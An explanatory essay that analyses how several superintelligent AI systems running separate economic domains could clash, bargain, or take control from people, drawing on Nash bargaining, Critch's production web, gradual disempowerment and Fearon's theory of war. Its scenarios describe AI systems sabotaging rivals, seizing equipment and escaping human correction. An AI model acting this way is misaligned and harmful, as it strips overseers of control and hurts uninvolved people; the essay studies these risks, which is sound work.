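# Several superintelligent AI systems running different parts of society: how they could clash, how disputes could be settled, and whether people could still decide

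## The scenario and the ideas needed to follow it

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition is close to the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many forecasts centre on a single such system or the project that builds it. According to the essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, most of the plausible scenarios in which human-level AI arrives soon lean towards a single system or project. But several superintelligences could exist at once, each running a different part of the economy and wanting different things. They might then dispute over electricity, land or computing power, and people would live with the results. Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it reliably picks actions that bring the outcome about, regardless of what goes on inside it.

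No AI system in late 2026 was a superintelligence, though some had done things that no person had managed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI was also speeding up its own development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models,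 estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot fully check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AI systems did less well at ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours at 46% in October, up from 23% in March. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

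### One superintelligence or several

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a superintelligence, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a ruler. If enough agents adopt a moral code that includes favouring others who follow it, and they can monitor and enforce compliance, holdouts gain by joining. If the code is detailed enough, it eventually guides the whole society.

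A multipolar scenario is a future shaped by several superintelligences, none of which can dominate the others. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines the term more loosely, as any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That definition also fits the world of 2026, which had no superintelligence and no single agent in control of the world.

The number of AI systems does not determine whether a world is multipolar or a singleton. Three superintelligences might together form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if each kept its own goals, if they agreed on common rules and could enforce them against any one of the three. A multipolar world could therefore become a singleton by getting very good at settling disputes. A system that ran nine tenths of the economy, on the other hand, would not be a singleton if a rival could shut down its power stations.

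Nobody knows which kind of world is more likely. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international bodies, and to the chance that one agency gains a decisive technological lead. His argument extrapolates from a single history, and he called the question open. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, takes seriously the alternative of a fairly stable balance among several AI systems, and describes the leading Western laboratories as largely planning for a singleton. OpenAI has since publicly taken a different position. Its *People must remain in control of the future* favours a market in which many firms succeed over a race with one winner. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,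 attributes that piece to the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Such a market would become a multipolar scenario only if the firms' systems were superintelligent and none of them could overpower the rest.

### Domains, principals and oversight

A domain is a part of the economy or society, such as electricity, freight or credit, that one decision-maker can run as a unit. A system controls a domain when it makes the decisions there and others cannot reverse those decisions, or replace the system, without suffering more harm than they can bear. A program that approves every loan in a country does not control credit if the banks can switch it off tomorrow and go back to loan officers. It comes much closer to controlling credit if switching it off would stop wages and supplier payments for two months.

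The principal of an AI system is the person or organisation that the system should act for, such as an electricity company or a ministry. A system can fail its principal by pursuing something else. It can also serve its principal faithfully and hurt everybody else, as a ruthless agent for a freight company might. Loyalty is therefore different from alignment, which is the degree to which a system's goals include what is good for people.

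Human oversight is people's ability to learn what AI systems do, judge it, and correct or stop it. If an AI system running the electricity grid cuts power to a district, the engineers overseeing it need to find out, work out whether the cut was justified, and be able to restore power if it was not. People can lose any one of these abilities while keeping the others.

People can sometimes judge work that is beyond them. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The Lean and Mathlib communities could still certify the proof, because experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis and several independent programs checked that the code proved exactly that statement. Few decisions about electricity can be checked against such a precise statement. Even the first ability, finding out what a system does, is becoming more difficult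 to exercise. OpenAI acknowledges that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

### A shortage of power

Consider three superintelligences in one country. System G runs the electricity grid for a public grid company, system F runs freight for a group of transport firms, and system C runs credit for a group of banks. These organisations are the systems' principals. No system can dominate the other two. F's trains and electric lorries need power from G, G needs F to deliver spare parts and fuel, and both borrow through C.

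A cold, windless winter leaves the country short of electricity. After all firm commitments are met, 100 units remain, and G and F each claim all 100. G would send the power to homes and hospitals, and F would use it to move goods. C makes no claim, but it has lent money to both.

The following numbers are invented to keep the sums easy. Each unit of power is worth one point to whichever system gets it, and each system cares only about the points it can expect on average. If the two fight, F wins all 100 units with probability 0.6 and G wins them with probability 0.4. Fighting costs each side 10 points, win or lose. Their expected results are:

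- F: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- G: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

These two values make up the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. They add up to 80, so fighting over the 100 units destroys 20 points of value. F accepts any division that gives it more than 50. G accepts any division that gives it more than 30, which leaves F less than 70. The bargaining range is therefore every division that gives F between 50 and 70, since both parties prefer these to fighting. In a case like this one, the width of the range always equals the total value that fighting destroys, here 10 + 10. If fighting destroyed nothing, the range would shrink to nothing and neither side would gain by settling.

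A fight between G and F would be a costly conflict, an outcome that is worse for every party than some other outcome they could have had. "Worse" refers to what each side can expect before the fight. F would end up with 90 points if it won, which is more than any settlement in the range would give it, and would be down 10 points if it lost.

The range does not determine where between 50 and 70 the two should settle. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed four conditions that a reasonable solution to such problems should meet. No other available division should be better for both parties. Parties in identical positions should gain equally. The solution should not change if one party's satisfaction is measured on a different scale, or if options that the parties would not have chosen are removed. Nash proved that the only rule meeting all four conditions is to choose the division that maximises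 the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If F receives x units, that product is (x − 50) × (70 − x).

| F gets | G gets | F's gain over fighting | G's gain over fighting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 55 | 45 | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 65 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 70 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The Nash solution gives F 60 units and G 40. Each side gets what it could expect from fighting, plus half of the 20 units they save by not fighting.

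What each side could expect from a fight affects this settlement even though no fight takes place. If F's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the disagreement point moves to 70 for F and 10 for G, and the Nash division becomes 80 to 20. Suppose instead that the odds stay the same but G would lose 30 points by fighting, whoever wins, perhaps because its equipment is fragile. G's fallback drops to 10, the shares for F that both sides would accept range from 50 to 90, and F now gets 70. Greater need does not change the division in this way. If every point on G's scale counted double, including its losses from fighting, G would still receive its original 40 units, because of Nash's condition about scales.

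Nash's theorem shows what follows from his four conditions. It doesn't predict how an AI system would bargain. The calculations also assume that both sides know the odds and what they would lose by fighting, that they can divide the power as finely as they want, and that they can trust each other to keep the deal. Where those assumptions fail, even very capable systems may fight.

### What a fight could look like

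Such systems could fight without weapons. In the mildest form of conflict, one system withholds a service from another. G could cut the power supply to freight depots, or F could leave G's replacement transformers undelivered. C could join in by refusing credit to one side. Sabotage is more serious, and might involve F feeding false figures into G's demand forecasts or corrupting the software in its substations. A system could also seize equipment, for instance by taking over a battery site and sending the output to its own lines. Force means physical attack by machines or by people the system pays.

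These forms differ in how easily people would notice them. A bombed substation is obvious, but a withheld delivery can look like an ordinary delay, so two systems could be in conflict for weeks before anyone outside understood why goods were late and lights were failing. The forms also differ in whom they harm. The 10 points that each side loses in the example count only what matters to F and G. They leave out the spoiled food, cold homes and cancelled operations that affect people who took no part in the dispute.

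### Keeping the peace, good terms and changeable terms

Three questions about a world like this are easy to confuse: whether the systems keep the peace, whether that peace is good for people, and whether people can change its terms. The power shortage shows how the answers can differ.

The Nash division gives F 60 units and G 40, and it avoids a fight. But suppose that homes and hospitals depend on G's share and need 55 units to get through the winter. They would be 15 units short. No other bargain would meet the need, because every division that F prefers to fighting gives G less than 50. A fight would leave them worse off on average, because F would take everything six times in ten. The people who depend on G's share are not part of the bargain, and in this calculation G gives no extra weight to the first 55 units.

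People could change the terms only by changing what the systems can expect to get if bargaining fails. If they could increase F's losses from fighting by 30 points, F's fallback would drop from 50 to 20 and the Nash division would move to 45 for F and 55 for G, exactly what the homes and hospitals need. Whether people would keep any such leverage over superintelligences is disputed.

People could be treated well under an arrangement run by AI systems and still be unable to change it. OpenAI writes of a single system that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Bostrom held that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that it might be permanently stable once formed. If people could not change a good arrangement, they would have no remedy if the systems' goals drifted or if people had misjudged those goals at the start.

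Trying to get better terms can also start a fight. Suppose a government orders G to keep 80 units, to be safe, but cannot make F comply. F would be left with 20, far less than the 50 it expects from a fight, so on these numbers it would fight.

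## How several AI systems could come to control separate parts of the economy

An AI system could take over a domain in four steps. At first, it recommends which power stations to run or which loans to grant, and a person decides. Next, it acts, but only after someone approves. At the third step, it acts alone, and people review the results afterwards. It controls the domain only at the fourth step, when others can no longer undo its decisions or replace it without unacceptable losses.

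A system can move from the third step to the fourth without changing, if people let the alternatives to it decay. Suppose a grid company lets G decide which power stations run, but keeps 200 engineers who could do the job by hand. If G failed, they would restore normal service within a day. Ten years later, only 20 of them remain, none has managed a winter peak without G, and the firms that sold rival software have closed. Restoring normal service would now take six months, so G controls the grid.

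An AI system can act without human approval and still not control its part of the economy. An automated trading firm's software, for example, buys and sells within thousandths of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade. But the firm's managers can switch it off, and other traders would pick up the business the same day. If every firm had automated and no experienced human traders were left, people could replace one program with another but could not go back to trading by hand. People can lose control of part of the economy in this way even if no single system takes it over.

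A grid dispatch program calculates which power stations should run, and an operator can overrule it. If the operator accepts 999 out of 1,000 recommendations, the program still needs approval but in practice comes close to acting alone. Approval is a real check only if the operator has the time and information to spot a bad recommendation. Even if operators always follow its recommendations, the program does not control the grid as long as the grid company can easily replace it.

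The hardest case is a company that an AI system runs for human shareholders. The shareholders can vote to dismiss the system, but first they must learn that something is wrong, agree on what to do, and find a replacement that can keep the factories going. If the company's suppliers deal only with other AI managers, at a speed no person can match, a human replacement might lose the main contracts in the first week. The shareholders would then own the company and collect its dividends without controlling it, though they might be content with that until they wanted to change something.

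### How far firms can delegate today

The results from OpenAI and Epoch AI showed that current AI agents still fail at ordinary work. They fail often enough that firms have a reason to keep people on long jobs who can check the work and recognise a failure.

Success rates measure whether an agent finishes a task, but they omit most of what matters for control, such as how much authority the agent gets from the person or firm it works for. Counting the firms that use agents would have a similar flaw, because a firm whose agent drafts emails would count as much as one whose agent signs contracts. To judge how close a system is to controlling a domain, one would need to know how long it would take to restore the service without that system and how much the interruption would cost. A bank or an electricity company could find out by running without the system for a day each year.

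### The production web

Companies might reach the third and fourth steps because their competitors do. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described this route in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) using several fictional stories about what he called the production web.

In the first story, technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff with almost no help from them. Firms that are slow to automate fall behind, so nearly every industry automates. The most automated firms close deals fastest and start trading among themselves. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities, and factories whose robots can make almost anything. In time this group needs nothing from other firms. Each member tries,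 loosely speaking, to maximise production in its own industry.

People benefit at first, because goods are very cheap and workers replaced by machines receive generous retirement packages. But the automated firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the payment records they need for audits. The courts offer little help, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting low prices. By the time people agree that the firms are acting against human survival, the facilities are too well defended, and too necessary for meeting basic needs, to be shut down. The firms eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

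Critch then changed the details of the story but kept the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the firms, and governments demand regular reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, which pushes stricter countries to relax their own rules. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one whose result hardly depends on who carries out which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different moments, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. If the production web works like this, correcting or shutting down one firm's AI system would not stop the handover, because a competitor would fill the gap, but reducing the competitive pressure might.

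These stories are conjecture, and they are incomplete because competition can explain why firms would produce as much as possible but not who gets the proceeds. A firm whose AI system faithfully served its shareholders would also automate and join the network. It could then spend its profits on whatever the shareholders wanted, including clean water, and its system would warn the board of any disaster it foresaw. For Critch's ending to happen, either the systems must fail the people they serve, or those people must see the danger and be unable to agree to stop.

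An invented example shows which of these is easier to believe. Two firms of equal size earn the same rate of return. One reinvests 99% of its earnings, while the other reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. By the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold and is more than two thirds the size of the first. Suppose instead that both reinvest 99%, but the second earns half the rate of return because its board insists on approving every large deal. When the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown only 100-fold and is a hundredth of the size. Slow human approval is therefore a much greater competitive disadvantage than spending on people.

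A board in the second firm's position might tell even a faithful AI manager to stop asking for approval. Every board might prefer that all of them kept checking, but a board that did so alone would put its firm at too great a disadvantage. AI systems could plausibly come to act without human approval in this way. It is harder to explain how people would lose control, because boards and governments would have to ignore their own systems' warnings until they could no longer take control back. Governments also have less to fear from competition than a single board does. A few large economies could agree to slow down together, and could bear the economic loss more easily than one firm acting by itself.

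### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of argument from the economy to culture and the state. The paper uses the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence over all three, rather than a sudden takeover. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and officials. AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens that dependence. A state that collects most of its revenue from automated firms has less reason to give its citizens a say.

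These losses could reinforce each other. Automated firms could use their wealth to influence politics, AI-made news and entertainment could change what voters ask for, and governments could then pass laws that speed up automation. This could happen without any AI system seizing control. Kulveit and colleagues think that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it, because the designers' firms and governments would still be under the same pressures.

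The strongest reply, made in the admittedly rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems earn wages, competition from ever more copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax anything above that. AI systems could also invest on their owners' behalf without owning anything themselves. Most people might still end up poor and powerless, because few people own much capital, but power would then be concentrated in human hands, which is not the outcome Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

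A similar reply applies to the state. The people who run the leading countries and AI companies number in the dozens. If they had truthful superintelligent advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to strike a deal. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that a world in which everybody loses power, despite technically aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also describes how these replies could fail. People might choose AI systems that flatter them, come to believe that AI systems deserve resources of their own, and dismiss the warnings of anyone whose adviser told the truth.

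Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, answers that a loyal adviser for every person would help only slightly, because states and corporations also pursue goals. The disagreement depends on how much control the head of an institution has over it. A chief executive who learns that full automation will leave her powerless can refuse it, but if her competitors automate, the board may replace her with someone who will follow them. A head of government with a secure majority has more freedom to refuse. The argument that owners will keep control is therefore strongest for the most powerful people and states, and weaker for a middling firm in a crowded market.

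Both the warning and these replies assume that people would lose control fairly smoothly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that speeds the process up but leave out the feedback that would slow it down, such as organised resistance. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who believe that a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, even if the bank was sound. In the same way, fear of losing control to AI could cause a political upheaval before any AI system was capable of taking control. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity. His historical parallels cannot show how likely one is, but they make a uniform handover to AI less plausible. One country might let AI run its freight while protests kept credit in human hands, and another might do the opposite. People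 could reverse some handovers, as long as they still had a workable alternative.

### Why the systems would want different things

An uneven handover would leave different systems in charge of different domains. Their goals would differ largely because their principals judged them by different results. The grid company would adjust G to prevent blackouts, the transport firms would adjust F to deliver on time, and the banks would keep C for as long as borrowers repaid. If the principals bought their systems in different years from different suppliers, nobody would have been responsible for making the goals compatible.

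The number of suppliers does not reliably indicate the number of parties in a dispute. G, F and C might all be copies of one model. If the copies shared a goal that they put above their principals' instructions, they could act as one system. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how a single AI might come to rule, treats agents with identical goals as one agent for this reason. Copies that followed different principals could still be rivals.

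Systems might also divide the world by territory. In the fastest of Critch's stories, automated organisations build factories that build more factories. Three of these organisations agree to split the Earth, and the space above it, into three sectors to avoid conflict. Each then fortifies its sector in case of war with the others.

### The polarity problem

Several AI systems might divide control only temporarily, until one of them takes over. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely a single winner is in a world with at least one AI system that plans strategically and seeks power. The answer depends on how far ahead the leading system is, how fast all the systems grow more powerful, how well the leader can block its rivals, and what resources it would need to conquer them.

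The first two together determine how much more powerful the leader is than the follower. If each system's power doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as powerful.

| Doubling time (d) | Leader's advantage with a 2-month lead | Leader's advantage with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.12 times | 1.41 times |
| 4 months | 1.41 times | 2.83 times |
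| 1 month | 4 times | 64 times |

A two-month lead makes the leader 12% more powerful than its rival when power doubles once a year, and four times as powerful when power doubles every month. To be ten times as powerful, the leader needs a lead of about 3.3 doubling times, which is 40 months in the first case and a little over three months in the second. If the lead stays the same length, halving the doubling time squares the ratio of the leader's power to its rival's. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is uncertain, but it suggests that the pace can change within a few years.

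In the formula, both systems grow at the same rate, so the ratio of their power stays constant. The ratio would rise if the leader's power also helped it grow faster. For example, if the leader starts out four times as powerful and doubles its power every month, while the follower doubles its power every two months, the leader will be 32 times as powerful after six months.

No single number can measure the power of an AI system. Factories, power stations and transmission lines take time to build however clever the builder is, so a system's control of the physical economy might take far longer to double than its skill at research or software design. A system could therefore have a large lead in research for years but only a small lead in everything else.

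### Attack, defence and delay

Even a large advantage in power helps the leader to eliminate a rival only if the leader can attack before the rival's defence is ready. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the leader needs time A to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The rival needs time D to prepare a defence and starts L later than the leader. The leader wins if A is less than L + D.

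If an attack takes ten weeks to prepare and a defence takes six, a rival that is three weeks behind has its defence ready in week nine, one week before the attack, and both systems survive. A rival that is five weeks behind would not be ready until week 11, after the attack. The defence is ready in time only if the rival's lag is shorter than the difference between the two preparation times, which here is four weeks.

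The time T that a system takes to become capable of attack or defence does not affect whether the leader can attack before its rival can defend itself. The leader can attack at T + A and the rival can defend itself at L + T + D. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that T is the same for both systems, so it cancels. This is consistent with the table above, because growth after the systems become capable can still shorten an attack or a defence.

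Nobody knows these times in advance, so the model also uses probabilities. In one example, the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defence 3, so on average the defence is ready 12 units before the attack. Allowing for uncertainty in all three times, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. With a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose these numbers as illustrations, and small changes in assumptions can move the result from one extreme to the other.

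Research on computer security suggests that the attacker has the advantage when both sides put little effort into finding flaws. If a program has 100 flaws that are equally easy to find, and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is a 99% chance that the defender fixes a different flaw from the one the attacker found. A defender that can find nearly all the flaws does much better. A superintelligence might be able to do this for its own software, but it would still have to protect railways and power lines, where repairs take longer than a software update.

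### When a leader would hold back

A leader that could win might still decide not to attack. If it values victory at 100 points, a failed attack at 0 and continued peace at 60, it gains on average by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If retaliation and lost trade lowered the value of a failed attack to −100, the leader would need a chance above 80%. If failure left it no worse off than peace, any chance of winning would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty.

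More rivals make an attack less attractive. If a leader has a 90% chance of beating each of five rivals and the outcomes are independent, it has only a 59% chance of beating them all, just below the 60% it needs in the example. It would also have to split its resources between five attacks. If all five rivals ran software with the same flaw, the outcomes would not be independent, and their number would protect them much less.

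Uncertainty about which system is ahead also makes it more likely that several will survive. A system that may be behind has a lower chance of winning and a greater need to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several survivors would probably be safer for people, and they see such uncertainty as one way to make that outcome more likely.

Conquest also has to be worthwhile. Strong people and countries often trade with weaker ones because, according to *Paths to singleton*, conquest is expensive and a rival's most valuable asset is often its own ability to work. AI could weaken the second reason. A system that seized a rival's computers could copy itself onto them and might use them as well as the rival did.

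A victim that could destroy some of what the attacker wants might still deter the attack. If F became strong enough to be certain of beating G, it could seize grid equipment worth 100 points. F would spend 30 points of effort and lose 20 points of trade, leaving a gain of 50. But if G could wreck equipment worth 60 points before it fell, F would lose 10 points overall by attacking. Other systems could also deter F by agreeing to punish any system that seized another's property.

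Peace of this kind might still be fragile. Preparing for conflict takes resources away from production, so a weaker system that had prepared might defeat a stronger one that had put everything into its business. All the systems would be better off if they only traded, and they might all prefer that. But the first to arm itself could gain a large advantage over the rest, so a power struggle could still begin.

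### Why today's rivalry may not last

Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, compete to build the most capable AI models. This rivalry is weak evidence that several superintelligences would coexist, because it depends on conditions that could change. Laws and courts discourage a leading company from sabotaging its competitors. Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, and a rival's success shows companies that are behind which line of research is worth trying. Companies that release models for anyone to download also help others catch up, though they can choose not to release their best ones.

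Commercial incentives also currently help keep any one company from pulling far ahead. A company that sells access to its best model lets its customers, and sometimes its rivals, benefit from its lead. *Paths to singleton* describes how this could stop if a project could earn more by keeping its AI in house and using it to improve itself than by renting it out. If each improvement also made the next one larger, competitors might never catch up. The market that OpenAI favours, in which many firms succeed, would therefore need leading companies to keep selling access even when they could earn more by keeping their models to themselves.

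Early handovers could create a lasting division of the economy that depends more on which AI system took over each part first than on which is most capable. The company with the best model may not run a single power station. A less capable system that has managed the grid for ten years has the contracts, the sensors, the operating data and perhaps the only staff who know the equipment. A more capable newcomer might find it cheaper to buy electricity from that system than to replace it.

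### Scale, specialisation and states

The main argument that a single AI system would overtake the rest is based on self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". A small lead could then become decisive, but this depends on whether improvements become harder to find. For example, the first round of self-improvement might raise a system's ability by 100%, the second by 50%, the third by 25% and the fourth by 12.5%. A leader that has finished two rounds before its rival has begun would be three times as capable. Once the leader has finished four rounds and the rival two, the leader would be only about 1.4 times as capable, although it would still be two rounds ahead.

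Copying gives large AI systems another advantage. Suppose training one general system costs 1,000 points and copying it costs almost nothing, while training a specialist costs 200 points for each domain. For an owner with three domains, the general system costs about 333 points per domain, so specialists are cheaper. For an owner with ten domains, it costs 100 points per domain, half as much as specialists. Specialists therefore find it harder to compete as one owner runs more domains.

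Human organisations lose some of the benefits of size because managers cannot watch everyone and employees have their own aims. Copies of an AI system that shared a goal would avoid much of this loss. Systems with different goals might get part of the same benefit by agreeing to merge, which would also be a way to settle disputes.

Specialisation makes it more likely that different AI systems will run different industries, but its effect is weaker than among people. Someone who spends ten years learning to run a power grid can't spend the same years learning to lend money, whereas a superintelligence could train a separate copy of itself for each job. It could not simply copy a rival's permits, private data or long-term contracts, and these may keep specialised systems in business.

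In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI might take the form of many services that each perform limited tasks, rather than a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. A freight service, for example, could plan routes very well without having any goal that involved controlling power stations. Such services would have much less reason to try to take over other parts of the economy. However, one company could still own most of them, and a company that combined them to run a whole domain might recreate the kind of agent that Drexler's design avoids.

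States may have more influence on the outcome than any of these economic forces. According to Jedlička, the United States government treats its AI industry as critical to its leadership and military dominance, and China is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. Neither country is likely to let the other's AI system run its electricity grid. A government can use money, computer chips and exclusive contracts to support a system that would lose in an open market, and it can threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks that system. This protection lasts as long as people still control the government and the government can carry out its threats.

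State backing could also reduce the number of systems inside each country. A government that wanted the strongest possible national system might put a single system in charge of the grid, the railways and the banks. G, F and C would then be parts of one system, and the dispute over scarce electricity would be between that system and its counterpart in a neighbouring country.

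## Why highly capable AI systems might still fight

A fight between G and F over scarce electricity would waste resources that a settlement would save, whether they worked for rival firms or rival countries. Two systems far more intelligent than people should be able to find a way to divide the electricity that both prefer to fighting. If they fight anyway, something must have stopped them from finding it, agreeing on it, or trusting each other to keep to it.

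The political scientist James Fearon studied the same puzzle for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and argued that many familiar explanations of war leave it unsolved. The lack of a world government, for instance, means that nothing prevents a state from attacking, but it does not explain why two states would pass up a deal that both prefer to war. Fearon proved that such deals always exist if the two sides can divide the disputed good as finely as they like, neither enjoys gambling, and both know that there is one true probability of victory. He then looked for what could keep rational leaders from reaching a deal. Each side may have reason to misrepresent what it knows about its own strength or resolve. One side may later gain by breaking the deal. The good may also not allow a compromise, though Fearon found this last obstacle less convincing.

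In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applied this analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The essay is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni. Clifton added miscoordination, which includes clashing commitments, to Fearon's obstacles, and discussed goals that make systems less averse to fighting. He argued informally that, apart from a few implausible cases, the resulting list is complete for systems that always choose what is best for them on average.

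Fearon's proof applies to any parties that meet its assumptions, including AI systems. Whether superintelligences would overcome the obstacles is conjecture, and the answer differs for each obstacle.

### Hidden strength

Suppose G does not know how strong F is. A strong F would win a fight with probability 0.8 and a weak F with probability 0.4. Each side still loses 10 points by fighting, so a strong F can expect 70 points from a fight and a weak F 30. G thinks there is a 25% chance that F is strong. G makes one final offer, and F accepts if it is at least as good as fighting.

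| G's offer to F | If F is weak (75%) | If F is strong (25%) | G's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units | F accepts and G keeps 70 | F fights and G expects 10 | 55 |
| 70 units | F accepts and G keeps 30 | F accepts and G keeps 30 | 30 |

G does best by offering 30, even though this leads to a fight in a quarter of cases. The low offer remains better as long as G puts the chance of a strong F below two thirds. If a fight breaks out, G has not made a mistake, because the risk was worth taking given what it knew.

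The example also illustrates an objection to Fearon. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Here G makes the same offer every time, and whether a fight follows depends on which kind of F it faces. Someone with all of G's information could give the odds of a fight but not say whether one would happen.

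G should ignore an announcement by F that it is strong, because a weak F would say the same in the hope of getting 70 units instead of 30. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". F would be more convincing if it did something a weak F would be afraid to do, such as disconnecting its depots from the grid and running them on its own generators. But such actions can also lead to a fight, and Fearon thought that costly signals might even raise the risk of war.

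A side can also lose its advantage by proving that it has one. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely. Similarly, F's advantage might be a flaw it has found in G's software, which G can repair if F demonstrates it.

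In the example, a strong F would gain nothing from proving its strength, even if it could do so safely. F expects 70 units if it fights and would get 70 if it convinced G, so G would keep everything saved by avoiding a fight. G could promise F 75 units in return for a proof, which would leave G with 25 instead of the 10 it expects from fighting a strong F. But once F had revealed its strength, G could cut the offer back to 70, so the promise has to bind G before F reveals anything. Clifton reports that a peaceful outcome is always available to systems that can make disclosure conditional on such a commitment.

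A more intelligent G could infer more about F from its purchases, network traffic and past behaviour. But F would also be better at concealing these things, so it is unclear which would gain. Superintelligences might solve the problem by inspecting copies of each other. Clifton suggests this might not work for a very complex system, because its willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that nobody could discover it without simulating the whole system, which would take a lot of computation.

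Intelligence should help more with plain errors of judgement. Suppose F thinks it would win with probability 0.6, while G puts its own chance at 0.7. F then wants more than 50 units and G wants more than 60, so no division satisfies both. Fearon held that fully rational parties with the same information would arrive at the same odds. If F and G disagree because the situation is too complicated for them, better reasoning should bring their estimates closer. However, each superintelligence would have to predict an opponent about as complicated as itself.

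### Deals that one side would later break

Two systems that know everything about each other can still fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose they have 100 units of power to divide in each of two winters, and whoever wins a fight takes all the power from then on. One system, F, has a 0.3 probability of winning a fight now, but new generators will raise that to 0.8 by the second winter. Each side loses 10 units if they fight.

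If G fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 points. If it waits, the most F can offer is all 100 units in the first winter. In the second winter, G would expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 points from a fight, so F could leave it with just 10 units. Waiting is therefore worth at most 110 points to G, so G attacks.

Both systems would prefer a deal to the early fight, from which F expects only 50 points. If F gave G everything in the first winter and 40 units in the second, G would have 140 points and F would have 60. Any share for G between 30 and 50 units in the second winter would leave both better off than fighting. But G knows in advance that F would gain by taking 90 units when that winter came, so G can't rely on F's promise to share, even if F sincerely wants peace today.

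In this example, G attacks whenever F's chance of winning will more than double. A rise from 0.3 to 0.5 would not lead to an attack, because F could offer G enough in the first winter to make up for the second. Fearon emphasised that the declining side attacks because it expects to have to accept a bad peace later, not because it expects to be attacked. The rising side has an incentive to delay, which the *Conflict* page of the textbook AI Safety, Ethics, and Society also lists among the effects of power shifts.

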